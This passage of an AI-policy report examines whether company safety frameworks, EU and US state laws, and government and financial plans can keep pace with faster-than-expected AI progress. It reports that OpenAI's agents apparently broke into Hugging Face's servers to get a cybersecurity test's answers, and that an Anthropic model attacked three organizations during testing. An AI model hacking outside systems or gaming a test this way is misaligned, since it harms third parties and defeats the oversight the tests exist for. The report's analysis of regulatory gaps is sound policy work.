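The company also dropped its promise to define the tests for the next danger level before its models reached the current one. In March 2025 it promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, explaining that dangerous abilities don't arrive neatly grouped into levels. That is probably true, but the old promise gave test designers more time to prepare.

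Anthropic removed the general promise to pause mainly because of competition. It argued that if it stopped while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the strongest models. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic must now delay in two situations if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic must wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it must match their safeguards before going ahead.

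Neither rule covers a race in which a close competitor has weak safeguards. Pressure to weaken safety measures would be greatest in such a race, and Anthropic would have no duty to wait. A sudden gain makes this worse, because Anthropic may have little time to learn what its competitors have. The company admits that it often won't have enough information to know whether a rule applies, and will then have to use its judgment.

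Techkoll reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against risks from advanced AI, and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticized Anthropic in November for racing toward AI that can build itself. Because they object to the race, a promise to match competitors' safeguards would hardly satisfy them.

Anthropic can answer that it remains free to pause in any situation, as it made clearer in version 3.1 of its framework. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that in November the company stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safeguards could keep up. The pause shows that Anthropic can be cautious without a binding promise, but outsiders can't plan around a pause that the company can end when it chooses.

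Competition is a serious argument against an unconditional promise to stop training, but a much weaker one against regular tests, a stated buffer, or designing the next tests early. Although these take staff time and computing power, a company could do all three without letting a competitor overtake it.

### Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

METR says company frameworks commonly include testing schedules and conditions for halting development, but stresses that each policy is different. The frameworks that four other large companies published in 2025 differ most in what happens when safeguards aren't ready.

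| Company and version | When it tests | If safeguards are not ready |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, February 2025 | During development, with repeat tests as training nears its end | Does not release a High-risk model; stops developing a Critical-risk one |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | During and after pretraining, before release, and at least every six months | Pauses development and release |
| Amazon, February 2025 | During training, before release and before major updates | Does not release the model |
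| xAI, August 2025 | Against fixed score limits on chosen benchmarks | May restrict or shut down a system that poses an imminent threat |

Microsoft's six-month testing rule is useful for models already in use, because better tools can make them more capable after release. But as with any fixed schedule, if the pace of progress doubles, twice as much can change between tests. Meta and Microsoft go further than Amazon by providing for halting development, which matters when a model is already dangerous inside the company.

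### Which provisions keep up with faster progress?

A rule keeps up with faster progress if it makes the company act sooner. Most such rules are optional, give no lead time, or apply only once a model already has the ability in question.

| Provision | Does faster progress bring action forward? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Google: more tests or new alert thresholds when the buffer shrinks | Yes | Optional |
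| Google: new assessment after a large gain in ability | Yes | First full assessment due only before external release |
| OpenAI: work on safeguards once a model seems likely to reach a threshold | Yes, if OpenAI's forecast is right | No lead time |
| OpenAI: halt at the Critical level | Yes | Starts when the danger has arrived |
| Anthropic: analysis of a much stronger model | Yes | Comes after the gain |
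| Anthropic: Risk Reports every three to six months | No | Assumes a steady pace |
| Anthropic: roadmap goals with target dates | No | Dates stay fixed as progress speeds up |
| Microsoft: new tests at least every six months | No | Assumes a steady pace |

Competition can also weaken safeguards when progress is fast. Google may accept a weaker safeguard if another company's public model has the same dangerous ability and less protection. OpenAI may lower its requirements after confirming that a competitor has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must then announce the change, avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor.

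These exceptions are defensible, since one company's safeguard prevents little harm if attackers can use an equally capable model elsewhere. But the faster competitors catch up, the sooner the exceptions apply. If a company needs six months to build a safeguard, its framework could stop requiring one that strong before the company finishes it.

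## Do laws in force allow for progress faster than expected?

Existing laws allow only partly for faster progress than expected. The European Commission can extend the EU's strictest rules to a model that turns out stronger than expected, but California would first have to amend its law. Both choose which models to regulate mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. As training methods improve, companies need fewer operations for the same abilities, so a dangerous model can use too little compute for the law to cover it.

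The main laws are the EU's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### How the EU can add a model

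The AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. Article 51 presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so the Commission can learn of a model months before anyone can test what it does.

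The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers the model's test results, size, training data and number of users, among other things. This is the Act's most useful provision for faster progress than expected, because it requires no change to the threshold. But the Commission has to find the model first, and developers have no duty to notify it of models below the threshold.

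Changing the threshold itself takes longer. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to keep up with technological developments, such as algorithmic improvements. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then have three months to object and can extend that period by three more. If training becomes six times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by 36% in three months and 59% in six.

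Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. They don't need the Commission's approval before release.

The Act is weaker on models that a company uses only internally. It does not cover research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The Act defines these tests as temporary trials of a system for its intended purpose, and an AI agent that escapes from a test hardly fits that definition.

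The EU has also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They will start in December 2027 instead of August 2026, or in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The postponement does not affect the rules for general-purpose models. Still, at 14 points a year, the best models will gain nearly 19 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in the 16 months between August 2026 and December 2027.

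### The Code of Practice asks for a forecast

Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, signatories divide risks into tiers, usually defined by what a model can do, and describe the safeguards each tier will need.

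Measure 1.1 of that chapter also requires Signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and joint forecasts. They must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

None of the company frameworks discussed above contains a public forecast of this kind. The Code's weakness is that it does not ask signatories to compare the forecast date with the time they need to prepare. The company in the opening example could satisfy the Code by giving a range of 6 to 24 months around its 12-month forecast, even though its nine-month safeguard would be late if the capability arrived in six months. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could find this problem by asking how long each safeguard takes to prepare. It could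 also compare the estimates with what happens and learn which companies habitually underestimate progress.

Two other provisions respond to speed. Signatories must allow a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable, and the margin must account for improvements in the model after the assessment. As in the company frameworks, nobody has fixed the size of the margin. Signatories must also run quick tests during development, at points they can define by time, training compute or stage of development. A company that ties its tests to compute will test more often when it scales up faster, but not when its methods improve.

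### California and New York

SB 53 covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the total includes operations used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original training run.

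California does not approve models either. Besides following its published framework, a large developer must publish a report on each new frontier model by the day of release. The state trusts companies to design their own safeguards and then checks what they disclose, an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policies, because acting too early could entrench bad rules. This plan is reasonable if dangerous abilities arrive slowly enough for lawmakers to use the evidence.

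SB 53 regulates internal use more than the AI Act does. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. Only 28 days passed between OpenAI's first conclusion about GPT-6 Astra and the model's release, so a quarterly summary could have arrived after the release. OpenAI announced its conclusion within a day, though the law did not require it to.

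California will be slow to change which models its law covers. From 1 January 2027 the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the Legislature can change them. An earlier draft of the law would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a developer by regulation. Lawmakers removed that power to meet opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). California laws normally take effect in the January after they pass, so a change recommended in January 2027 would probably apply from January 2028. An urgent bill can apply at once, but it needs a two-thirds majority.

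New York planned a stricter law, then brought it closer to California's, keeping the compute figure of 10^26. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Financial Services will have broad authority to make and enforce rules. New York could therefore demand more detailed disclosures sooner than California. However, the compute figure is in the statute, so changing it would probably still take a new law.

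### When must companies report an incident?

California and New York set widely different deadlines for a first report. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* gives California's deadline, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, gives New York's.

| Rules | Deadline |
|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
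| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public |
| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours |

A short reporting deadline helps only if the law requires the incident to be reported. OpenAI's agents apparently attacked Hugging Face in July to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. An official at California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, adds that the law's author, Scott Wiener, now thinks the governor should have signed his broader 2024 bill.

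An AI agent that breaks into another company's servers and injures nobody can be a clear warning without fitting any category of incident that companies must report under the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025). These categories are harm from a catastrophic risk, some incidents that cause death or injury, and deception by a model that materially increases catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

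Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, instead blames reliance on the 10^26 FLOPs compute threshold for leaving the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Even if he is right, a lower threshold would not have been enough, because the incident would still have had to meet the definition. New York's 72-hour deadline has the same limitation if its definition proves as narrow.

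### How better methods weaken a compute threshold

If training becomes g times as efficient each year, an ability that takes C operations today will take C / g^t operations after t years. Estimates of g include about three, from the data that showed Bio Anchors was wrong, and about six, from Epoch AI. The post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* gives a much higher figure. A critic replied that this result depends mainly on models such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

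The table starts from an ability that takes 10^26 operations today, exactly California's threshold.

| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Falls below the EU's 10^25 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

If compute efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model could have the same dangerous ability two years later with about 2.8% of the compute. The critic's objection matters less here than for measuring research progress. Even if the first company to reach an ability used compute wastefully, its competitors can still match it soon afterwards with far less.

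Compute has also become a worse guide because training has changed. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pretraining took 90% to 99% of a model's compute, and more pretraining compute reliably produced a better model. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that developers now rely heavily on other methods, such as reasoning training, artificial data and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers. Regulators often don't count the compute behind these methods. The AI Act's recitals, which explain how to read the law, do count the compute used to generate artificial data, but SB 53 doesn't mention artificial data.

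Anthropic's figures show that regulators who rely on a fixed threshold can miss leading models as well as followers' models. Better training methods don't necessarily bring the newest models below the threshold, because companies can use the savings for larger training runs. In that case, regulators would miss only the followers' models.

### Does state law still reach Anthropic?

Kaplan disclosed on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many used considerably fewer. McCandlish confirmed that the figures include reinforcement learning, so the models are below the threshold even by California's method of counting. Willison (2025) reported that, according to Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also below 10^26, though later models would be "much bigger".

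Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer under state law. A company qualifies in California once it has trained or begun to train a single model above 10^26 operations, and Kaplan said only that "most" models were below that threshold. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Kaplan's statement is consistent with higher figures for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable. McCandlish's remark that a lower threshold might bring more Claude models under regulation also suggests that some are already covered. Anthropic has not published a figure for each model, so outsiders can't be certain.

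However, SB 53 requires frontier developers to produce release reports, incident reports and internal-use summaries only for their frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic could release a model below that threshold that was better at hacking than Mythos, and the law would not require a report on it. Anthropic publishes reports on such models anyway, but another company might not.

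The gap matters most for unreleased models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's own version of the capabilities index, 6.9 points above its best public model. That lead equals about six months of progress at the industry's recent pace. The public learned of the model because Kaplan chose to publish the score. California will receive a risk summary about it only if its training used more than 10^26 operations.

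Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in the future without any single run above 10^26. A new company that did so would be entirely outside California's and New York's laws. The EU's law would probably still cover it, since the EU threshold is lower, at 10^25.

### Why lawmakers still use compute

The strongest argument for a compute threshold is that a company knows before training whether its model will cross it, whereas a hacking test can only be run once the model exists. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that companies can apply early, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. Compute meets the first two conditions well. It also spares most small companies, since few can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations.

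Compute meets the third condition less well. AI companies usually keep how much they use secret for competitive reasons, and outsiders had overestimated Anthropic's figure. An auditor with access to a company's records could tell which models the law covers, but the public can't.

Supporters also defend compute as a first filter that only selects models for closer examination. That defense works for the EU, where the Commission can add a model the filter missed and a company can argue that its model should not be included. It works less well in California, where nobody can add a missed model.

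Lowering the threshold would catch models trained more efficiently, but also many harmless ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. Epoch AI concludes that regulators with a fixed threshold will have to supervise many models or keep raising the threshold. No single figure will stay right for long, because efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold and the growing number of models is a reason to raise it.

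One alternative is a relative threshold, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expect this to capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year. It would keep the number of covered models from growing, but because the threshold rises with the largest runs, it would miss more of the models that reach high capability with less compute.

A threshold based on ability would track danger more closely. The EU already allows for one, since the Commission can consider test results when it designates a model. But test results come after training, and developers could test carelessly to stay below the threshold.

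Regulators could also cover whole companies, for example those that spend more than a certain amount on AI research. The law would then apply to all of a company's models, whatever their size. New York has moved slightly in this direction. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the state now uses revenue instead of compute to decide which developers count as large. But a developer must still have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and a well-funded startup may have no revenue.

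These tests miss different models, so a law could cover any model that meets at least one of them. A compute test would give early notice, and an ability test would catch efficient models that use too little compute to meet the compute test.

### What can regulators do within days?

The Act gives the Commission strong powers but sets no deadline for using them. The Commission can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, require a company to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly sales. For a company that sells $65 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's pace in September, the maximum fine would be nearly $2 billion.

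The first case has taken months. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, and Anthropic disclosed that its own model had attacked three organizations during testing. The Commission's powers began on 2 August. By 14 October the AI Office had asked both companies for information because the documents they had shared voluntarily were insufficient in its view, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

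By then, five or six months will have passed since the attacks, and OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in the meantime. Some of the delay occurred because the powers had not yet taken effect, and that will not recur. The legal uncertainty may last longer. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the attacks could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but lawyers doubt that the Act covers such research, as Constantin (2026) also reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. If the lawyers are right, the Commission has little power over a dangerous model until the company puts it on the market.

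California has fewer options under SB 53. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to O'Melveny. At its September pace, Anthropic earns that much in about eight minutes. The law gives no official the power to delay a model's release or halt a company's internal use of it.

New York will have a specialized office, which was still unnamed when Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* described the law. The office will need technical staff before it can judge an urgent report within 72 hours of an incident.

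### What governments can do without a new law

Governments can respond faster through bodies that already exist. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in only four days because OpenAI cooperated and the test network was already built. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024 that allow it to test their models before release. Both bodies need the companies' consent to test models, and neither can block a model because of what it finds.

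Emergency powers can let a government compel companies to act. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies, that made companies report training runs above 10^26 operations and the results of their safety tests. Even this order gave the government 90 days to start collecting reports. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A president could issue a similar order without a new law, as long as Congress keeps that part of the act in force.

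Britain's Civil Contingencies Act lets ministers make emergency regulations at once if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers would need evidence of an emergency, which might not exist while a dangerous model is still inside a company. They would also need to know what to order, so a government that wants to use such powers within days has to write a plan beforehand.

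An early briefing gives officials time to protect likely targets. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency can order civilian federal agencies to repair or disconnect vulnerable software. When investigators discovered a major breach through SolarWinds software in December 2020, it ordered agencies to disconnect the software the same day. If a company warned it about a new hacking ability several weeks before release, agencies could repair their systems first. But neither the AI Act nor the two state laws require a developer to brief security agencies when it discovers such an ability, so the company decides how much notice to give.

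## Are stalls planned for more seriously than sudden gains?

Financial regulators have planned for a crash in the value of AI companies more thoroughly than governments have planned for a sudden gain in what AI can do. The gap is narrowest in British finance, where regulators are also preparing for cyberattacks by much stronger models. Elsewhere, officials have written scenarios of very fast progress but have done little in response.

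Plans for stalls and plans for sudden gains can be compared on six items. A serious plan names a scenario, so that everyone prepares for the same event, and puts a number on its size, so that they can check whether their preparations are sufficient. It specifies a trigger, which is an observation that puts the plan into effect, and a body responsible for acting on it. It also has money or staff in reserve, and a rehearsal to expose mistakes while they do little harm.

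A plan with all six can still fail. Ireland's two largest banks passed a European stress test in July 2010, and four months later the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks' losses.

### How regulators plan for a crash

The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) includes a scenario in which investors lower their expectations of AI's productivity and profits. American share prices fall 45% over six quarters. The extra interest that companies pay to borrow, compared with governments, rises by 3.5 percentage points. British output falls by 2.2 points, or roughly £65 billion a year. More expensive borrowing accounts for about half of the lost output and lower share prices for about a third.

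Share prices have fallen this far before. The main index of American shares lost nearly half its value between 2000 and 2002, when the dot-com boom ended. In October 2025, the IMF compared the AI boom with the dot-com boom.

The Bank of England concluded that British banks could survive such a crash because they had already passed harder tests. The 2025 test assumed that the economy would shrink by 5% and unemployment would double, according to MyJoyOnline. But government bond markets keep working in the AI scenario, and the Bank acknowledged that the damage could be greater if those markets came under pressure. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned in the November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of a growing risk that several weaknesses in the financial system would cause trouble at once.

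The reserve against a crash is bank capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or lenders lose anything. The Committee currently requires banks to hold extra capital equal to 2% of their British loans, adjusted for risk, so a bank with £100 billion of such loans must hold an extra £2 billion. If the Committee drops the requirement in a crisis, the bank can lose that £2 billion and keep lending.

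No particular fall in share prices triggers this step, so the Committee has to use its judgment. But it can act quickly. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, it cut the requirement to zero with immediate effect.

Regulators have also lowered some reserves while warning of a crash. In December 2025 the Bank announced the first cut in bank capital requirements since 2008 and, in the same report, warned of a "sharp correction" in technology shares, according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*. Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026) reports that a year later the Committee kept its benchmark for major banks at 13% but planned to lower other minimum requirements. The Bank made the 2025 cut after banks passed its stress test, which is a reasonable basis if the test was hard enough.

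More than 40 financial firms are taking part in a Bank of England exercise that simulates a global recession. In the scenario, share prices fall 35% and the British economy shrinks by 4%, according to the Miami Herald's *Bank of England tests resilience of private markets to severe global shock* (2026). Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that the scenario also assumes lower AI valuations and a setback to AI development. The exercise therefore includes a stall, but only as one effect of a geopolitical shock. The Bank may make AI the main subject of its next exercise of this kind but has not decided.

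Other institutions are watching for a crash too. In its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), the ECB counts AI valuations among the main risks to the euro area and expects banks there to suffer mainly through their links with investment funds and other non-banks. Kurtenbach's *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports that the IMF assumes in its October forecast that the boom in AI demand will moderate. The Nightly's *AI bubble or boom on the radar for economists* describes the IMF's worst case as a sharp drop in technology investment and a prolonged fall in share prices.

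### A crash is not the same as a stall

AI companies' share prices could crash even while their models keep improving. Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, warned in November that profits could arrive late, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). Profits could be late if businesses are slow to adopt good models.

Fast progress could also cause losses. Most of the debt that pays for data centers runs for more than ten years, and a data center that can't support the newest chips may lose much of its value long before the debt is due. Early in 2026, the release of new AI models made investors doubt the future of some software companies. Regulators are therefore planning for falling asset prices, whatever the cause. The same bank capital would absorb losses from a stall or a sudden gain.

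The amount at stake has repeatedly outgrown analysts' forecasts. In December 2025 analysts expected Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle to invest less than $600 billion in 2028. By July they expected over $1 trillion. These companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

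AI companies have a weaker duty to prepare than banks do. American securities law requires public companies to describe the main risks to their business. For a company that has committed to buying computing power years ahead, those risks include slower AI progress and weaker demand. But the law doesn't require the company to set aside money to cover them.

### What governments have written about fast progress

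The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures. Progress slows in two and continues on its present trend in two more. In the fifth, Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental work by 2030, companies and countries neglect safety as they race each other, and AI systems that don't act as intended pose severe risks.

Take-Off is more likely than its place at the end of the range suggests. In January, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimated a 50% chance of similar AI by December 2030.

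The Office gives Take-Off a date but no probability. It leaves out anything the British government might do, so that departments can test their own policies against each future. Departments have used an earlier set of scenarios this way, so the work has had some effect, but a department can test a policy and leave it unchanged. The scenarios are explicitly not government policy, and they don't oblige anyone to act if progress starts to resemble Take-Off.

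They can also go out of date before they appear. The Office wrote the earlier set in 2023 and published it in April 2025. When the length of task that a model can complete doubles every seven months, it quadruples in 14 months.

International work covers a similar range. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, describes four scenarios, from stalled to accelerated progress. According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, the paper contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026, in which scientists summarize the evidence on AI risks for governments. But Hobbs and colleagues state that their paper does not represent the official views of the OECD or its members, and the safety report does not recommend particular policies. Neither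 document commits a government to prepare for the accelerated case.

Economists estimate the effects of faster gains, but they treat those gains as good news. In January the IMF estimated that higher productivity from AI could add 0.3 percentage points to world growth in 2026 and between 0.1 and 0.8 points a year after that, according to FNNews (2026). A finance ministry can use these figures to plan its budget, but they don't help an official decide which safeguards to build.

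### British finance prepares for stronger hackers

Financial regulators have gone further in preparing for a sudden gain in AI's hacking ability. In its July report, the Bank of England set out three scenarios that differ in how fast models improve, how soon criminals can use them, and how quickly companies repair their software. In the best case, defenders find and fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. In the middle case, large firms cope, but an attack on a shared supplier disrupts many of them at once. In the worst case, models improve rapidly, criminals soon get them, and the number of known but unrepaired flaws rises sharply.

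The Bank gives no figure for the worst case in these scenarios, although the number of unrepaired flaws would be a natural choice. Suppose a firm normally finds and repairs 20 flaws a month, and a new AI model starts finding 400. If the firm triples its repairs to 60, it still falls 340 behind each month, and after three months it has 1,020 known flaws that an attacker could use. A regulator could set a trigger at, say, three months' worth of unrepaired flaws.

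A twentyfold rise is realistic. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported fixing 423 bugs in one month, about 20 times its usual number. It evidently had enough staff to do this, but many projects that depend on volunteers don't. By 22 May, Anthropic had used Claude Mythos Preview to find 23,019 possible flaws in freely available software and had reported 1,596 of them, or 7%, to the software's maintainers. The rest still have to be checked, though some may be false alarms.

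Regulators responded to Mythos Preview within weeks and are still adding to their preparations. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) describes most of the later steps.

| Step | When | Time since the Mythos Preview announcement |
|---|---|---|
| The Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority tell firms how to prepare | May 2026 | 1 month |
| Forum opens for firms, regulators and security officials to share information | July 2026 | 3 months |
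| Financial authorities rehearse several AI-related cyber incidents at once | December 2026 | 8 months |
| Stress test of the financial sector includes advanced AI | 2027 | At least 9 months |

This is fast by regulators' standards, but AI moved faster. OpenAI concluded in August that GPT-6 Astra might have reached its Critical level for hacking, four months after the Mythos Preview announcement and four months before the first of these rehearsals. (An industry exercise in October dealt with the failure of a large cloud provider, which doesn't require any advance in AI.) If the 2027 test is based on the models available when it is written, firms will rehearse against attackers with outdated AI. The Bank seems aware of this danger, since it told firms not to assume that the models' present limitations will last.

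Outside finance, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and several companies practiced responding to a security incident involving AI in June 2024. Practice in coordinating a response to one incident is useful after a sudden gain, but it doesn't test whether safeguards would be ready in time.

### How the plans compare

The table applies the six items to British plans, which are unusually well documented.

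| Item | Crash in AI valuations | AI cyberattacks on finance | Fast AI progress in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named scenario | Yes | Yes, three | Yes, Take-Off |
| Number | American shares fall 45%, British output 2.2 points | None for the worst case | A date, 2030, but no probability |
| Trigger | No fixed figure; the Committee judges | None stated | None stated |
| Responsible body | Financial Policy Committee | Several financial authorities together | Each department for its own policies |
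| Reserve | Extra bank capital of 2% | Firms' own staff and recovery systems | None attached to the scenario |
| Rehearsal | Past bank tests and a current exercise with over 40 firms | One in December, another in 2027 | Workshops, if departments want them |

The plan for a crash is the most complete and lacks only a fixed trigger. Plans for cyberattacks on finance are the next most complete and mainly lack a number. For fast progress in general, which would include sudden gains in biology or in AI's ability to evade human control, the government has a scenario and a date but no commitment to act.

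Company safety frameworks fill part of this gap by setting triggers of the kind the government scenarios lack. OpenAI's framework, for example, has a rule to halt development at the Critical level. But a company's trigger applies only to its own models, and others have to repair the software or protect the laboratories that a stronger model threatens.

The difference between governments' plans may be smaller than it appears in the table. Central banks publish their tests partly to reassure depositors and investors. Security agencies have good reasons to keep their plans secret, so they may have prepared for sudden gains without disclosing it publicly.

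### Are there good reasons for the difference?

A crash is easier to plan for than a sudden gain in AI capability. Regulators can study earlier crashes, measure the losses in money and watch prices daily. They also know who is responsible for the planning. The law requires the Financial Policy Committee to publish a report on threats to the financial system twice a year, so a risk such as AI debt gets a regular review even when the news is good.

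A sudden gain has few precedents, and many organizations would have to deal with its effects. If AI suddenly became much better at hacking, hospitals, banks and software companies would each have to repair their own systems. A jump in biological ability would concern health officials and the companies that sell DNA. Each of these groups might reasonably expect another to pay for the preparations.

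Uncertainty is a weaker excuse for leaving out numbers, because a stress test doesn't need a forecast. This holds even if, as the Government Office for Science argues, more data and calculation will not remove the uncertainty when even the range of outcomes is unknown. The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026), for example, uses an explicitly hypothetical recession that is severe but plausible, and asks firms what they would do.

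A government could test itself in the same way by assuming that the best models gain 14 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in six months instead of a year, and asking each department which of its safeguards would be late. Officials would only have to agree that this could happen, not how likely it is. Few could call the assumption far-fetched, since METR's estimate for Anthropic in November was already about double the earlier pace.

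Safety frameworks say little about stalls, which makes sense because a capability that arrives a year late gives the company another year to finish the safeguard. The exception is a stall that ruins the company's finances. A developer that runs short of money might lay off safety staff while millions of people still use its models and attackers still look for ways around the safeguards. A reserve to fund monitoring through a crash would therefore be worth having even if progress stopped.

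### Do fast scenarios already get too much attention?

Some people would draw the opposite lesson, that officials spend too much time on dramatic futures and too little on a financial crash or the harm AI does today. Some evidence supports this view. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI but not those for the most capable models. *Beyond the AI Hype*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, also found signs of a bubble, including inflated valuations and companies that call ordinary products AI.

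But the same study found real technical advances and substantial revenue, so an overpriced market doesn't show that fast progress is unlikely. The fast case doesn't dominate official work either. Take-Off is one of five British scenarios, and the IMF's central forecast assumes that demand for AI will cool.

Much of the preparation for sudden gains also helps with existing problems. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organizations to fix known flaws quickly, control who can use their systems and practice recovering from an attack. A hospital that does this is safer from today's criminals, even if no stronger model appears next year. Other preparations, such as designing tests for abilities no model has yet, compete for specialists who could work on present harms.

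The complaint is more convincing about present harms than about a crash. A job applicant who suspects that faulty software caused their rejection may have to wait until December 2027 for the EU's rules on such software. Banks already have capital set aside for a crash, and a committee can release it the same day.

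## How early should preparations be made when forecasts may be wrong?

A safeguard should be ready well before the median forecast date if having it late would do more damage than having it early. How long before depends on how much worse it is to be late, and on whether the people responsible could still finish the work if they waited for a clear sign that the capability was coming.

### A rule for unequal costs

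Suppose that each month a dangerous capability exists without its safeguard costs L, and each month a finished safeguard waits for the capability costs E. The second cost includes maintenance and any inconvenience to users. A company can find the best date by asking what happens if it finishes one month later. If the capability has already arrived, the extra month costs L. If it hasn't, the extra month saves E. If p is the probability that the capability has arrived by then, delay pays on average as long as

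p × L < (1 − p) × E

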